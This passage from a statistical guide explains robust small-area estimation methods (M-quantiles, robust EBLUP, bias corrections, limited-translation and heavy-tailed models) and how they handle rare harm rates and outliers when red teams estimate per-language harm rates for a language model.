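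This bias matters for red teams because very harmful responses are at the top of the scale, so limiting their influence will usually lower the estimated average. A correction can restore some of the influence of real extremes, but it also increases variance. Bugallo, Morales and colleagues (2024) explain in *Temporal M-quantile models and robust bias-corrected small area predictors* that the errors around a subgroup's line can be expected to cancel out only if the subgroup's average q-score is close to 0.5. The uncorrected estimate is therefore least trustworthy for unusual subgroups, including the most dangerous ones.

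Pfeffermann similarly judges that the mixed model is more efficient if its assumptions hold, but that M-quantile estimates can be more robust if they don't.

### The robust EBLUP

An evaluator can also keep the random effects and limit the influence of extreme values within the mixed model. Sinha and Rao proposed this in 2009, after simulations showed that the EBLUP was efficient for normal data but very sensitive to outliers, as *Robust Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimation* (2019) recounts. Their robust EBLUP applies Huber's function when estimating the regression coefficients, the variances and the subgroup effects.

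For the nested-error model from the section on individual responses, the robust subgroup effect u_i solves

Σ ψ((y_ij − x_ij′β − u_i)/σ_e)/σ_e − ψ(u_i/σ_u)/σ_u = 0

The sum pulls the estimate towards the subgroup's own scores, and the last term pulls it back towards the regression prediction. Without the caps, the solution is the ordinary EBLUP.

Suppose V's predicted score is 0.15, and the standard deviation is 0.05 between subgroups and 0.10 between responses within a subgroup. The ordinary EBLUP gives V's mean of 0.27 a weight of 0.56, so the estimate is 0.22. The robust version counts the score of 0.95 as only 0.13 above its estimate, which is 0.14.

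The cap on the last term has the opposite effect for a subgroup whose responses consistently score high. The pull back towards the prediction stops growing beyond a certain distance, so for given variances the robust EBLUP moves such a subgroup's estimate less than the ordinary EBLUP does. In practice, however, the robust method also reduces the influence of unusual subgroups on its estimate of σ_u, which strengthens the pull.

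Which method does best also depends on whether the outliers are stray responses or unusual subgroups. In *Outlier robust small area estimation*, Chambers, Chandra and colleagues (2014) simulated 40 areas with either 5 or 15 observations each. When 3% of the individual values came from a distribution with a much higher mean and variance, the robust EBLUP and the M-quantile estimates both had smaller errors than the ordinary EBLUP. In another scenario, four whole areas had unusually high averages. The robust EBLUP lost most of its advantage there, and the M-quantile estimates did worse than the ordinary EBLUP because their bias increased sharply.

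A language in which the model is consistently unsafe resembles the second scenario. M-quantile estimates are therefore better suited to handling occasional strange scores from a judge than to finding a dangerous subgroup.

Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, describe new versions of the robust EBLUP for local poverty measures. In simulations with individual outliers, these were much more accurate than the non-robust methods.

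### A test on Dutch retailers

Smith, Bocci and colleagues (2020), in *Robust estimation for small domains in business surveys*, compared the methods on tax records for 63,958 Dutch retail businesses. They drew 500 samples of 5,074 businesses, with 21 to 769 from each of 20 industries, and estimated each industry's total turnover, using the previous year's turnover as the main predictor. Because the records covered every business, they could compare the estimates with the true totals.

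| Estimate | Average error | Error in the worst industry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9.86% | 24.9% |
| Direct, adjusted for the previous year's turnover | 3.78% | 9.7% |
| EBLUP | 6.92% | 24.1% |
| EBLUP, variance depends on business size | 3.32% | 8.2% |
| Robust regression, no industry effects | 1.95% | 5.4% |
| M-quantile | 1.67% | 5.0% |

A few very large outliers distorted the ordinary EBLUP so much that the adjusted direct estimate was more accurate. M-quantile estimates were the most accurate of the six. The ranking hardly changed when Smith and colleagues removed the 29 most influential businesses from the population.

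The robust EBLUP is missing from the table because its algorithm had trouble converging. Once Huber's function had reduced the influence of the outliers, the estimated variance between industries was close to zero. A red team with eight subgroups could easily have the same problem.

A red team should expect much worse results than these. Turnover in one year had a 0.996 correlation with turnover in the next, so a regression that ignored the outliers could predict most businesses' turnover almost perfectly. Robust regression without industry effects did nearly as well as the M-quantile method, which suggests that most of the gain came from fitting the shared relationship robustly. Predictors of harm scores are far weaker, and a red team without a good one has much less to gain.

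### Choosing the tuning constant

The usual value of c, 1.345, gives the Huber estimate 95% efficiency when errors are normally distributed, so its variance is only about 5% higher than that of the mean. A lower value gives more protection against outliers but makes the estimate less precise when there are none. For V's five scores, the estimate is 0.117 with c = 0.5, 0.125 with c = 1.345 and 0.156 with c = 3. When c is above about 9.2, the cap no longer affects any score, and the estimate is the mean, 0.27.

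The 95% figure applies only at q = 0.5, but the Chambers-Tzavidis method uses lines for every q. *Scale estimation and data-driven tuning constant selection for M-quantile regression* (Dawber, Salvati and colleagues, 2020) presents two ways to choose c from the data. The first chooses a separate value for each q, the one that minimises the estimated variance of the coefficients. The second chooses a single value for all the lines, the one that brings the fitted M-quantiles closest to those of uncontaminated normal data. The single value is simpler to use for small area estimation, which needs the whole set of lines.

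In simulations with 10,000 observations, the method that minimises variance typically set the tuning constant to 1.4 at q = 0.5 when 5% of the errors came from a distribution with a far larger variance, and to 0.7 when 20% did. The method reduced the variability of the coefficients in most settings, generally by 10% or less, compared with the fixed value of 1.345. The selected values were less stable in smaller samples, and the smallest sample tested had 100 observations. A red team with fewer than 100 observations should keep 1.345 as its main choice and show how the estimates change with a lower and a higher value.

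The measure of spread, s, also matters, because the cap is c times s. Many applications use the median distance of the scores from the fitted M-quantile line. When q is near 0 or 1, nearly all the scores are on one side of the line, so this distance is large and the cap rarely takes effect. Dawber and colleagues recommend measuring the spread of the residuals around their own median instead. Without predictors, this gives the same s for every q, as in the examples above.

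Either version can fail on graded harm scores. If a judge gives more than half of the responses a score of exactly 0, as is likely when harm is rare, the MAD of the scores is zero. This makes the cap zero, and the equation for the Huber estimate divides by zero. Adding predictors may not help, since the fitted line may pass through most of the zeros. An evaluator should therefore look at the distribution of scores before fitting a model. If most scores are identical, it is probably better to analyze a yes/no label with a stated threshold.

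## M-quantile estimates from yes/no labels

Many judges label responses only as harmful or harmless, so evaluators who want to use M-quantiles need a version for yes/no data. Chambers and colleagues developed one in their 2016 paper on UK unemployment. It did well in simulations where the true rates were between 40% and 90%, but at the rates typical of red teaming it can give estimates far below the observed rates.

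### Why M-quantiles exist when quantiles fail

Each harmful response has the value 1 and each harmless one 0. If 5% of responses are harmful, the quantile is 0 for every order below 0.95 and 1 for every order above it. At exactly 0.95, any number from 0 to 1 qualifies, so the quantile isn't unique. Quantiles are also uninformative about the harm rate, since the median is 0 whether the rate is 5% or 45%.

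An M-quantile depends on how far each value lies from the estimate, as well as on which side. For a harm rate p, the M-quantile Q of order q is the point where the upward pull of the ones balances the downward pull of the zeros:

p × q × ψ((1 − Q)/s) = (1 − p) × (1 − q) × ψ(Q/s)

Here ψ is the influence function and s is the measure of spread, as for graded scores. Chambers and colleagues note that this equation has a single solution, strictly between 0 and 1, if ψ is continuous and never decreases.

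The solution is simplest for expectiles, where ψ(u) = u and s cancels out. Writing odds(p) for p/(1 − p),

odds(Q) = odds(q) × odds(p)

The expectile at q = 0.5 always equals the harm rate. With a harm rate of 5%, the expectile is 1.7% at q = 0.25 and 13.6% at q = 0.75.

### The logistic equation and its correction

To add predictors without letting predictions fall below 0 or rise above 1, Chambers and colleagues make the log-odds of the M-quantile linear:

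log(Q_j / (1 − Q_j)) = x_j′β(q)

The coefficients for each order q solve

Σ w_j σ_j x_j [ψ_q(r_j) − a_j] = 0

where r_j = (y_j − Q_j)/σ_j is the distance between the label and the prediction, in units of σ_j = √(Q_j(1 − Q_j)). The function ψ_q is Huber's function with the unequal weights for order q. The weight w_j can reduce the influence of responses with unusual predictor values, and setting it to 1 turns this feature off. The last term, a_j, is a consistency correction:

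a_j = Q_j ψ_q((1 − Q_j)/σ_j) − (1 − Q_j) ψ_q(Q_j/σ_j)

The correction a_j comes from a robust logistic regression method that Cantoni and Ronchetti published in 2001. At q = 0.5, it is the average pull that the labels would have if Q_j were the true probability. This average would be zero for symmetric data, but yes/no labels for rare harm are very asymmetric. For expectiles, a_j is zero because nothing is capped.

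A model without predictors shows why the correction matters. At a predicted rate of 5%, a harmful response has a residual of 0.95/0.218, or 4.36, which Huber's function cuts to the usual cap of c = 1.345. This reduces the response's influence on the estimate by more than two-thirds. A harmless response has a residual of −0.23, which the cap doesn't affect. The cap reduces the influence of every harmful response whenever the predicted rate is below 1/(1 + c²), or 36%.

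Without the correction, the equation at q = 0.5 becomes

p × c = (1 − p) × √odds(Q), so odds(Q) = c² × odds(p)²

If 5% of the responses are harmful, the central estimate is 1.809 × 0.00277 = 0.0050, or 0.5%, a tenth of the observed rate. An observed rate of 20% would become 10.2%. The estimates are lower than the observed rates because the method treats harmful responses as outliers.

With the correction, the same equation simplifies to

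(p − Q) × [ψ((1 − Q)/σ) + ψ(Q/σ)] = 0

The bracket is always positive, so Q = p and the central estimate is the raw proportion for any value of c. This removes the bias, but it also removes any protection against a wrong label, which now has the same effect as it would on the direct estimate. Capping can still help in a model with predictors, where it limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the other data.

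Dawber and Chambers call the need for the correction "debatable" and see strong arguments for leaving it out, because that would make the estimates more robust. The calculation above suggests that leaving it out would be a serious mistake for harm rates of a few percent.

### Turning labels into q-scores

With graded scores, a response's q-score is the order of the line that passes through it. A logistic curve never reaches 0 or 1, so it can't pass through a yes/no label. Chambers and colleagues consider three ways to define a q-score for these labels.

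Definition A uses m_j, the order of the curve that predicts exactly 50% for a response with the same predictors, and sets

q_j = (m_j + y_j)/2

When harm is rare, only curves of very high order reach 50%, so m_j is close to 1. A harmless response then gets a q-score slightly below 0.5, and a harmful one gets a score close to 1.

Definition B has the same form but takes m_j from a quantile regression, which assumes that each label depends on whether a hidden continuous variable is above zero. The two definitions are identical for expectiles.

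Chambers and colleagues reject both because the q-scores bunch around two values. If the predictors are useless and half of the labels are 1, every q-score is either 0.25 or 0.75. They prefer Definition C, which sets the M-quantile, instead of the q-score, at a halfway point:

M-quantile of order q_j = (central prediction + y_j)/2

If the central prediction is 30%, for example, a harmless response's q-score is the order of the curve that predicts 15%, and a harmful response's is the order of the curve that predicts 65%. Less expected labels get more extreme q-scores. As with graded scores, the analyst then averages the q-scores in each subgroup and predicts the subgroup's rate from the curve whose order equals that average.

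Definition C doesn't fully remove the bunching. With expectiles, it also gives q-scores of 0.25 and 0.75 in the example with useless predictors and evenly split labels. Without predictors, any definition can produce only two different q-scores, one for each label.

Chambers and colleagues tested how well the average q-scores from Definition C capture differences between areas. They simulated 200 areas with 25 observations each from a logistic mixed model. The average q-scores correlated at 0.80 with the true area effects, compared with 0.89 for the mixed model's estimates. That is a respectable result given that the data suited the mixed model, but the overall rate in this simulation was about 50%.

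### Unemployment in 406 UK districts

The main application is to the UK unemployment survey described earlier. Chambers and colleagues used both the M-quantile method and the official logistic mixed model to estimate the number of unemployed people in each of the 406 local authority districts. The predictors included age, sex, region and the number of people registered as unemployed.

| Comparison with the direct estimates | M-quantile | Mixed model |
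|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Goodness-of-fit statistic (rejected above 454.0) | 412.6 | 209.5 |

The goodness-of-fit statistic adds up the squared differences between the model-based and direct estimates, each divided by the sum of their estimated squared errors. Both methods pass, although the M-quantile estimates are further from the direct ones.

Neither comparison establishes which method is more accurate. The direct estimates are noisy, so an estimate that follows them closely may reproduce their errors. The correlation would be the same if every estimate were half its proper size. Because the estimates are totals, which tend to be larger in districts with more people, differences in population could also contribute to the correlation. The goodness-of-fit test compares levels, but it isn't very sensitive to a moderate bias because the direct estimates for most districts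 have standard errors of more than 20%.

Relative to the size of the estimates, both methods had much smaller estimated errors than direct estimation. The M-quantile errors were generally smaller than the mixed model's, especially in districts with few unemployed people in the sample. Chambers and colleagues suggest that the mixed model may have had trouble predicting the random effects there. However, the true unemployment figures were unknown, so these errors are each method's own estimates.

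Chambers, Salvati and Tzavidis also estimated poverty in Tuscany in an earlier draft of the paper, *Semiparametric small area estimation for binary outcomes with applications to unemployment*. The survey covered 1,560 households in 29 of the region's 57 local labour areas. In those areas, the M-quantile estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the direct estimates, slightly above the mixed model's 0.95. The gains over direct estimation were smaller than in the UK, but still substantial in areas with few sampled households.

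Dawber and Chambers tried the binary version on their Australian farm data, with a yes/no label for whether each farm was worth more than 1.2 million dollars. The three models compared much as they had for the continuous values, and the only evidence is again plots of the fitted curves.

### Simulations with known rates

Simulations give a better test because the true rates are known. Chambers and colleagues generated 1,000 populations from a logistic mixed model with one predictor, each with 50 areas of 100 people, and sampled either 10 or 20 people per area. In a second version, they contaminated 1% of the sample by setting the predictor to 20, well above its normal maximum of 12.5, and the label to 0. At that predictor value, the true model would almost always give a label of 1.

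The table shows the typical error (the median across areas of the root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Method | 10 per area, clean | 10 per area, contaminated | 20 per area, clean | 20 per area, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Logistic mixed model | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Expectile | 5.1 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| M-quantile, c = 1.345 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

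With clean data, the three model-based methods were equally accurate, and at ten people per area their errors were less than half the direct estimate's. Contamination increased the errors of the mixed model and the expectiles but hardly affected the M-quantile estimates. At ten people per area, it also biased the mixed model by −2.0 points, compared with +0.5 for M-quantiles.

This is good evidence that the method can handle a few badly recorded cases. A red team's log could contain similar errors, such as a prompt with both the wrong length and the wrong harm label. But the contamination harmed the estimates by distorting the predictor's slope. A model without predictors has no slope, and its central estimate is the raw proportion with or without the cap.

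The true proportions in these simulations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Harm rates on unmodified prompts are usually far lower, so the simulations don't test the method under the conditions most red teams would face.

### The bootstrap error estimate

Chambers and colleagues offer two estimates of the mean squared error. One is a formula based on a linear approximation, which treats each subgroup's average q-score as known. The other, which they recommend, is a random effect block bootstrap:

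1. For each response, calculate a residual on the log-odds scale: the prediction from the curve for its own q-score minus the central prediction. Shift the residuals so that they average zero.
2. For each subgroup in turn, pick one of the original subgroups at random and draw residuals from it with replacement.
3. Add these to the central predictions, convert the results to probabilities, and simulate a yes/no label for everyone in the population.
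4. Sample from the simulated population in the same way as the original survey, and calculate the M-quantile estimates.
5. Repeat many times, and average the squared differences between the estimates and the simulated true rates.

Taking a whole set of residuals from one subgroup preserves the similarity of responses within subgroups without assuming normally distributed subgroup effects. An evaluator who defines the harm rate as a probability should compare the estimates with the average simulated probability in each subgroup, not the proportion of simulated labels.

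In the simulations with ten people per area, intervals from both methods contained the true rate 94% to 95% of the time. According to the draft by Chambers and colleagues, the formula underestimated the mean squared error by 5% to 7%, while the bootstrap underestimated it by less than 1%. The bootstrap's estimates also varied less from sample to sample.

These results cover the same range of true rates, 0.4 to 0.9. A mean squared error also doesn't show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. A red team using the bootstrap should therefore also calculate the average difference between the estimates and the simulated true rates.

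### What happens when harm is rare

The effect of Definition C at low rates follows from the published formulas. Suppose that there are no predictors, the analyst uses expectiles, and 8% of all responses are harmful. The central prediction is then 8%. The halfway point is 4% for a harmless response and 54% for a harmful one. Since odds(Q) = odds(q) × odds(p), the q-score of each response has odds equal to the odds of its halfway point divided by the odds of 8%:

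- harmless: 0.0417 / 0.0870 = 0.479, so q = 0.324
- harmful: 1.174 / 0.0870 = 13.5, so q = 0.931

In a subgroup where exactly 8% of responses are harmful, the average q-score is 0.08 × 0.931 + 0.92 × 0.324 = 0.373. Its odds are 0.594, and multiplying them by the odds of 8% gives odds of 0.0516, which is a predicted harm rate of 4.9%, although both the subgroup and the whole sample have a rate of 8%.

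In a subgroup with three harmful responses out of ten, the average q-score is 0.506 and the predicted rate is 8.2%. A subgroup's estimate reaches the overall rate of 8% only when its observed rate reaches 29%. If every response in a subgroup were harmful, the estimate would be 54%.

The bias arises because the method averages the q-scores instead of the halfway points. In a sample with 8% harm, the halfway point is 46 percentage points above the overall rate for a harmful response and 4 below it for a harmless one, and these differences average to zero across the sample. The q-score is 0.43 above the middle value of 0.5 for a harmful response and 0.18 below it for a harmless one, so the 92% of responses that are harmless pull the average below 0.5.

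Averaging the halfway points themselves would give an estimate midway between the subgroup's own rate and the overall rate. That would be ordinary partial pooling with a weight of one half for every subgroup, regardless of size.

The next table shows the same calculation for a subgroup whose observed rate equals the overall rate. An unbiased method would leave that rate unchanged.

| Observed rate, in the subgroup and overall | Estimate, Definition C with expectiles |
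|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 93.6% |

As harm becomes rarer, the estimate falls towards half the observed rate. The errors are small when the rate is between 40% and 90%, which helps explain why the simulations didn't reveal the problem.

### The running example

The table below applies the binary method to the eight invented subgroups, which have an overall rate of 8.1%. The column for c = 1.345 uses the consistency correction exactly as Chambers and colleagues print it.

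| Subgroup | Harmful / total | EBLUP | Definition C, expectiles | Definition C, c = 1.345 | Definition A, expectiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/200 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| B | 12/120 | 10.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| C | 4/80 | 5.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| D | 9/60 | 14.0% | 5.9% | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| E | 2/40 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| F | 4/20 | 15.7% | 6.6% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
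| G | 0/12 | 5.7% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 7.0% |
| H | 3/10 | 18.0% | 8.3% | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| Harmful responses implied | 44 | 44 | 27 | 34 | 44 |

The last row is the sum of each estimate multiplied by its subgroup's sample size. Definition C with expectiles implies 27 harmful responses, but the team observed 44. The version with c = 1.345 is less biased but still implies only 34. Leaving out the correction would be much worse, reducing H's estimate to 2.3%.

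Dawber and Chambers write that the correction makes each M-quantile consistent for the expectile of the same order, whatever the value of c. If so, the two Definition C columns should agree. But the printed formula matches the expectile only at q = 0.5. An evaluator using existing software should check which correction it applies, because the choice changes H's estimate from 8.3% to 13.9%.

Definition A, which Chambers and colleagues rejected, preserves the overall level much better. Without predictors, m_j is 1 minus the overall rate, so a subgroup at the overall rate has an average q-score of exactly 0.5 and keeps its rate. However, the definition pools large subgroups far too heavily. It moves subgroup A from 5% to 7.7%, even though A has 200 responses.

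Like the method for graded scores, these versions all ignore the sample size. A subgroup with 300 harmful responses out of 1,000 would get the same estimate as H, with three out of ten, although its own data would be conclusive. In a survey, keeping the observed labels partly makes up for this, because the sample can be a sizeable share of each area (10% or 20% in the simulations). A red team estimating a probability doesn't have that benefit.

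The method is also inconsistent in how it treats subgroups with no data. It assigns them a q-score of 0.5, so an untested ninth language would get the overall rate of 8.1%, but a tested language with an observed rate of exactly 8.1% would get 5.0% under Definition C with expectiles.

### Possible repairs and alternatives

The closest published discussion is about counts, such as the number of disease cases. The usual rule for counts adjusts the q-score only when the count is zero, and Dawber and Chambers object that this artificially skews the q-scores. They don't raise a similar objection to Definition C, which they say has the intuitive property of giving less probable labels more extreme q-scores.

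*Expectile regression for multicategory outcomes with application to small area estimation* (Dawber, Salvati and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to outcomes with several categories. The paper estimates the share of people in each labour market position in 611 Italian areas. In its simulations, the method was much faster than multinomial mixed models and gave reliable results. A red team could use such a model if its judge distinguished between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. But expectiles don't cap the influence of any label, and an evaluator would have to check how the method handles a category that appears in only a few percent of responses.

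An evaluator who doubts that the subgroup effects are normally distributed can drop that assumption and keep the mixed model. *Semiparametric empirical best prediction for small area estimation of unemployment indicators* (Marino, Ranalli and colleagues, 2019) does this for Italian data in which 6.6% of people were unemployed, a rate much closer to typical harm rates. The sample covered 453 of the 611 areas, with between 13 and 3,301 people in each. The paper replaces the normal distribution with a small number of classes, and estimates each class's effect and its share of the areas from the data. The estimate for an area is an average over the classes, weighted by how probable each class is given that area's data.

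Suppose this method put 70% of languages in a class with a 5% harm rate and the other 30% in a class with a 20% rate. H, with three harmful responses out of ten, would have an 89% probability of being in the high-rate class, so its estimate would be 18.4%. G would have a 5% probability and an estimate of 5.8%. These estimates are close to the EBLUPs, and unlike the average q-score, the class probabilities move toward 0 or 1 as the sample grows. However, no estimate can exceed the rate of the highest class, and eight subgroups are too few to estimate the class rates reliably.

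In *Small area estimation with generalized random forests*, Frink and Schmid (2024) replace the linear part of the model with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They developed the method to estimate poverty rates in Mexico. It could suit a red team with thousands of responses and many predictors, but not one with 44 harmful responses.

### When to use the binary version

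The binary M-quantile method is a reasonable choice when harm rates are between about 40% and 90%, the model has useful predictors, and some log entries are likely to be wrong. Rates that high can occur under strong attacks or when the team counts the best of many attempts. The method should then be about as accurate as a logistic mixed model on clean data and more accurate on contaminated data. Using c = 1.345 with the consistency correction is preferable to using expectiles, which lost their accuracy when the data were contaminated.

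For rates below about 20%, a beta-binomial or logistic mixed model is a better choice than M-quantiles. An evaluator who still uses M-quantiles can check the estimates by adding up the harmful responses they imply, as in the last row of the table, and comparing the total with the number observed. If the total is much lower, the method is underestimating harm across the subgroups as a whole.

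## Deciding whether an extreme result is an error or a finding

Robust methods limit the influence of extreme values, which helps if those values are mistakes. In safety testing, however, an extreme value may come from the weakness the team is looking for. A refusal that the judge misread and real bomb-making instructions can both have a harm score of 0.95, so someone has to check the response rather than rely on a formula.

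### Representative and non-representative outliers

Ray Chambers drew the standard distinction between representative and non-representative outliers in 1986, and *Robust Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimation* quotes his definition. A representative outlier is a correct value that is extreme but not unique, so the unsampled cases probably include more like it. A non-representative outlier is either an error or a correct value that is unique.

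An extreme result is a non-representative outlier if it comes from a judge marking a refusal as harmful, or from a broken run, such as one in which the team forgot to load the model's usual safety instructions. The team should correct or remove these results. A disguised request that gets past the model's safeguards, and would still do so if reworded, produces a representative outlier, which should count in the harm rate at full weight.

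Extreme results that appear only once are a bigger problem in surveys than in red teaming, because a red team can send the same prompt again, while a statistician can't create a second copy of a village's only factory. If a prompt produces harm in one run out of fifty, the harmful response is worth keeping in the data because it is evidence that the prompt has roughly a 2% chance of producing harm.

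### Extreme responses and extreme subgroups

An extreme response is far from the others in its subgroup, like the score of 0.95 in language V. An extreme subgroup has an average or a harm rate far from the model's prediction, even if none of its responses looks unusual. In the running example, H comes closest to being an extreme subgroup, with three harmful responses out of ten. With yes/no labels and no predictors, only a subgroup can be extreme, because every harmful response has the same value of 1.

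An extreme subgroup result can also be an error. H's 30% might come from a translation that changed the meaning of the prompts, or from a judge with a poor grasp of the language.

Statistical models can help decide which responses to read first. *Robust Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimation* assumes that a small share of responses come from a distribution with a larger variance, and estimates that share from the data. In a survey data set with one suspected outlier, the method flagged that observation. But the method would flag a real weakness just as readily as a labelling error.

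### Why robust estimates are biased

The robust EBLUP and the basic M-quantile estimator both assume that deviations from the fitted model cancel out across the untested prompts. Chambers and colleagues (2014) call such estimators "projective" because they project the behaviour of the ordinary cases onto all the others. The assumption fails when the outliers have a different mean from the ordinary cases. If 97% of a model's responses have an average harm score of 0.10 and the other 3% average 0.90, the true average is 0.124, but a method that ignored the extreme 3% would give 0.10 however much data the team collected.

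Chambers and colleagues restore part of what the robust fit leaves out:

corrected estimate = robust estimate + (1/n_i) Σ ω φ(r_j/ω)

Here r_j is the difference between the score of response j and its robust prediction, and ω is a robust measure of the spread of these differences within the subgroup. The method has two influence functions. The first, ψ, has a tight cap of 1.345 and keeps outliers from distorting the fitted model. The second, φ, has a looser cap, usually 3, and lets outliers back into the estimate to a limited extent. The same correction works for M-quantile estimates and for the robust EBLUP. (In surveys, the correction applies only to the unsampled part of the population. An evaluator estimating an average over all possible responses should apply it in full.)

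For V's five scores, the robust estimate was 0.125 and the spread was 0.074. The scores differ from 0.125 by −0.075, −0.025, −0.025, 0.025 and 0.825. A cap of three units of spread reduces the last difference to 0.222, so the average difference is 0.024, and adding it to the robust estimate gives a corrected estimate of about 0.15. With a cap of six units, the corrected estimate would be 0.19. With no cap, the average difference is 0.145 and the corrected estimate equals the mean, 0.27.

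If the score of 0.95 is an error, the team should drop it and report the mean of the other four, which is 0.10. If the score is correct, the plain mean of 0.27 is the unbiased estimate. If the team can't find out whether the score is correct, the corrected estimate of 0.15 is a compromise.

### How well the correction works

Chambers and colleagues tested the correction in the 40-area simulations described earlier. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true average. The last two columns cover only the four areas with unusually high averages.

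| Method | No outliers | Outlying values | Unusual areas | Unusual areas, with outlying values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBLUP | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| Robust EBLUP | 0.82 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.44 |
| M-quantile | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Robust EBLUP, corrected | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| M-quantile, corrected | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

The correction made the estimates more accurate in the unusual areas, especially for the M-quantile method, where it removed nearly all the bias if the data didn't also contain outlying values. In ordinary areas it made the estimates less accurate, because the variance it added outweighed the bias it removed. A red team that mainly wants to find unusual subgroups can reasonably accept that loss of accuracy.

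A second test used realistic data on the acidity risk of lakes in the north-eastern United States. The region's 21,026 lakes fall into 113 groups, and the test drew samples from the 86 groups that an earlier survey had reached. The correction reduced the M-quantile bias from −23.0% to −6.2% and the typical error from 35.1% to 31.6%. It also reduced the robust EBLUP's bias from −13.1% to −4.1%, but slightly increased its typical error from 30.6% to 31.9%.

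In the Dutch retail data, Smith and colleagues found that correcting the M-quantile estimates without a cap raised their average error from 1.67% to 9.48%. With caps of 1, 2 and 3, the average errors were 1.64%, 1.81% and 2.02%. The most accurate results came from caps below 1.345, but the theory rules out such caps because φ is supposed to be the looser function. Smith and colleagues see no objective way to choose the cap and recommend checking how much the estimates depend on it.

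*Outlier Robust Small Domain Estimation Via Bias Correction And Robust Bootstrapping* points out that the correction is also noisy when a subgroup has few responses, because it is itself a direct estimate. The paper describes an alternative from 2013 that shares information about outliers across subgroups. This makes the correction more stable, but it also allows one language's extreme responses to affect another language's estimate.

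Outliers also distort the error estimates. In the simulated areas with both kinds of outlier, the usual Prasad-Rao formula understated the EBLUP's typical error by 41%. A bootstrap understated the robust EBLUP's typical error by 31% and the corrected version's by 13%.

### Limiting how far pooling moves a subgroup

For an extreme subgroup, the main risk is that pooling will hide it. The limited-translation estimator of Efron and Morris follows the pooled estimate but never moves more than a set distance from the subgroup's own data. For a subgroup whose observed rate is above the mean,

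limited estimate = the larger of (pooled estimate) and (direct estimate − d × standard error)

With d = 1, the limit for H is its standard error of 8.6 points. The EBLUP moved H by 12 points, from 30% to 18.0%, so the limited estimate is 30 − 8.6, or 21.4%. The other seven estimates don't change, because pooling moved each by less than one standard error.

The next table shows the typical error for H, in percentage points, at several possible true rates. It uses the mean and weight from the running example.

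| True rate in H | Direct | EBLUP | EBLUP with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 14.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| 40% | 15.5 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| 50% | 15.8 | 24.9 | 17.5 |

The limit adds about one point of error if H is ordinary and removes more than seven if half of its responses are harmful. Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, show that this pattern is general. The mean squared error of ordinary pooling keeps growing as a group's true value moves away from the mean, while the error of the limited version levels off. By their formula, if the normal model were right, the limit used here would lose about 8% of the reduction in mean squared error that pooling would bring for H.

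Efron and Morris used a tighter limit on the baseball data. It kept 80% of the expected reduction in error from pooling and cut the worst-case mean squared error for a single player from 4.6 times that of the direct estimate to 1.5 times. But it increased the largest actual error, which was for Thurman Munson, who hit .178 in his first 45 at-bats and .316 afterwards. Full pooling predicted .244, while the limited version predicted .218 because it stayed closer to his unlucky start.

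In red teaming, the equivalent of Munson is a language with a high true harm rate that happens to produce no harm in a small sample. An evaluator who worries more about missing danger than about overstating it could therefore limit how far pooling lowers high rates, but let it raise low rates in full. The estimates would then be too high on average, and the evaluator should disclose this in the report.

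### Heavy-tailed subgroup effects

Another option is to replace the model's normal distribution with one that has heavier tails. Under a normal distribution, subgroups far from the mean are very rare, so the model treats much of an extreme result as chance and pulls it strongly toward the mean. Heavier tails allow for the occasional exceptional subgroup, so the model pulls extreme results in less.

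*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) applies this approach to the same baseball data. A double exponential distribution limits how far any estimate can move, much as Efron and Morris do by hand. With a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails, the other groups have almost no effect on a group's estimate when its own data strongly conflict with them. Suitable heavy-tailed distributions gave a smaller squared error than James-Stein estimation.

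However, a heavy-tailed model still pulls an extreme estimate toward the mean when a subgroup has as little data as H. The table compares H's actual result with a hypothetical one that has the same rate but four times as many responses. The heavy-tailed model uses a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance as the normal model.

| Estimate for H | 3 harmful out of 10 | 12 harmful out of 40 |
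|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30% | 30% |
| EBLUP | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| EBLUP with limit | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Heavy-tailed effects | 16.7% | 26.0% |

With ten responses, the heavy-tailed model pools H slightly more than the normal model does, because the t distribution also puts more subgroups close to the mean and ten responses are too few to show that H isn't one of them. With forty responses, the heavy-tailed model treats H as more exceptional and pools it less.

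*Robust Hierarchical Bayes Small Area Estimation* mentions work from 2006 that tried a t distribution either for the true rates or for the sampling errors. The choice matters because heavy-tailed true rates reduce the pooling of an extreme subgroup, while heavy-tailed sampling errors increase it by treating the result as an unusually bad sample. Heavy-tailed sampling errors could make sense if the judge sometimes fails on a whole batch, but not for keeping a dangerous subgroup's high estimate from being pooled toward the average.

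### Restoring the spread of the rates

Constrained estimates stretch the pooled estimates, which are too close together, back to the spread of the true rates. One simple version replaces the shrinkage weight with its square root:

constrained estimate_i = μ + √γ_i × (p_i − μ)

Under the model, p_i − μ has variance A + D_i. Multiplying this difference by √γ_i changes its variance to A, the variance of the true rates. In the running example, H's estimate becomes 22.6% and G's becomes 3.4%. The standard deviation of the eight estimates rises from 5.1 points to 7.0, which matches the model's estimate for the true rates.

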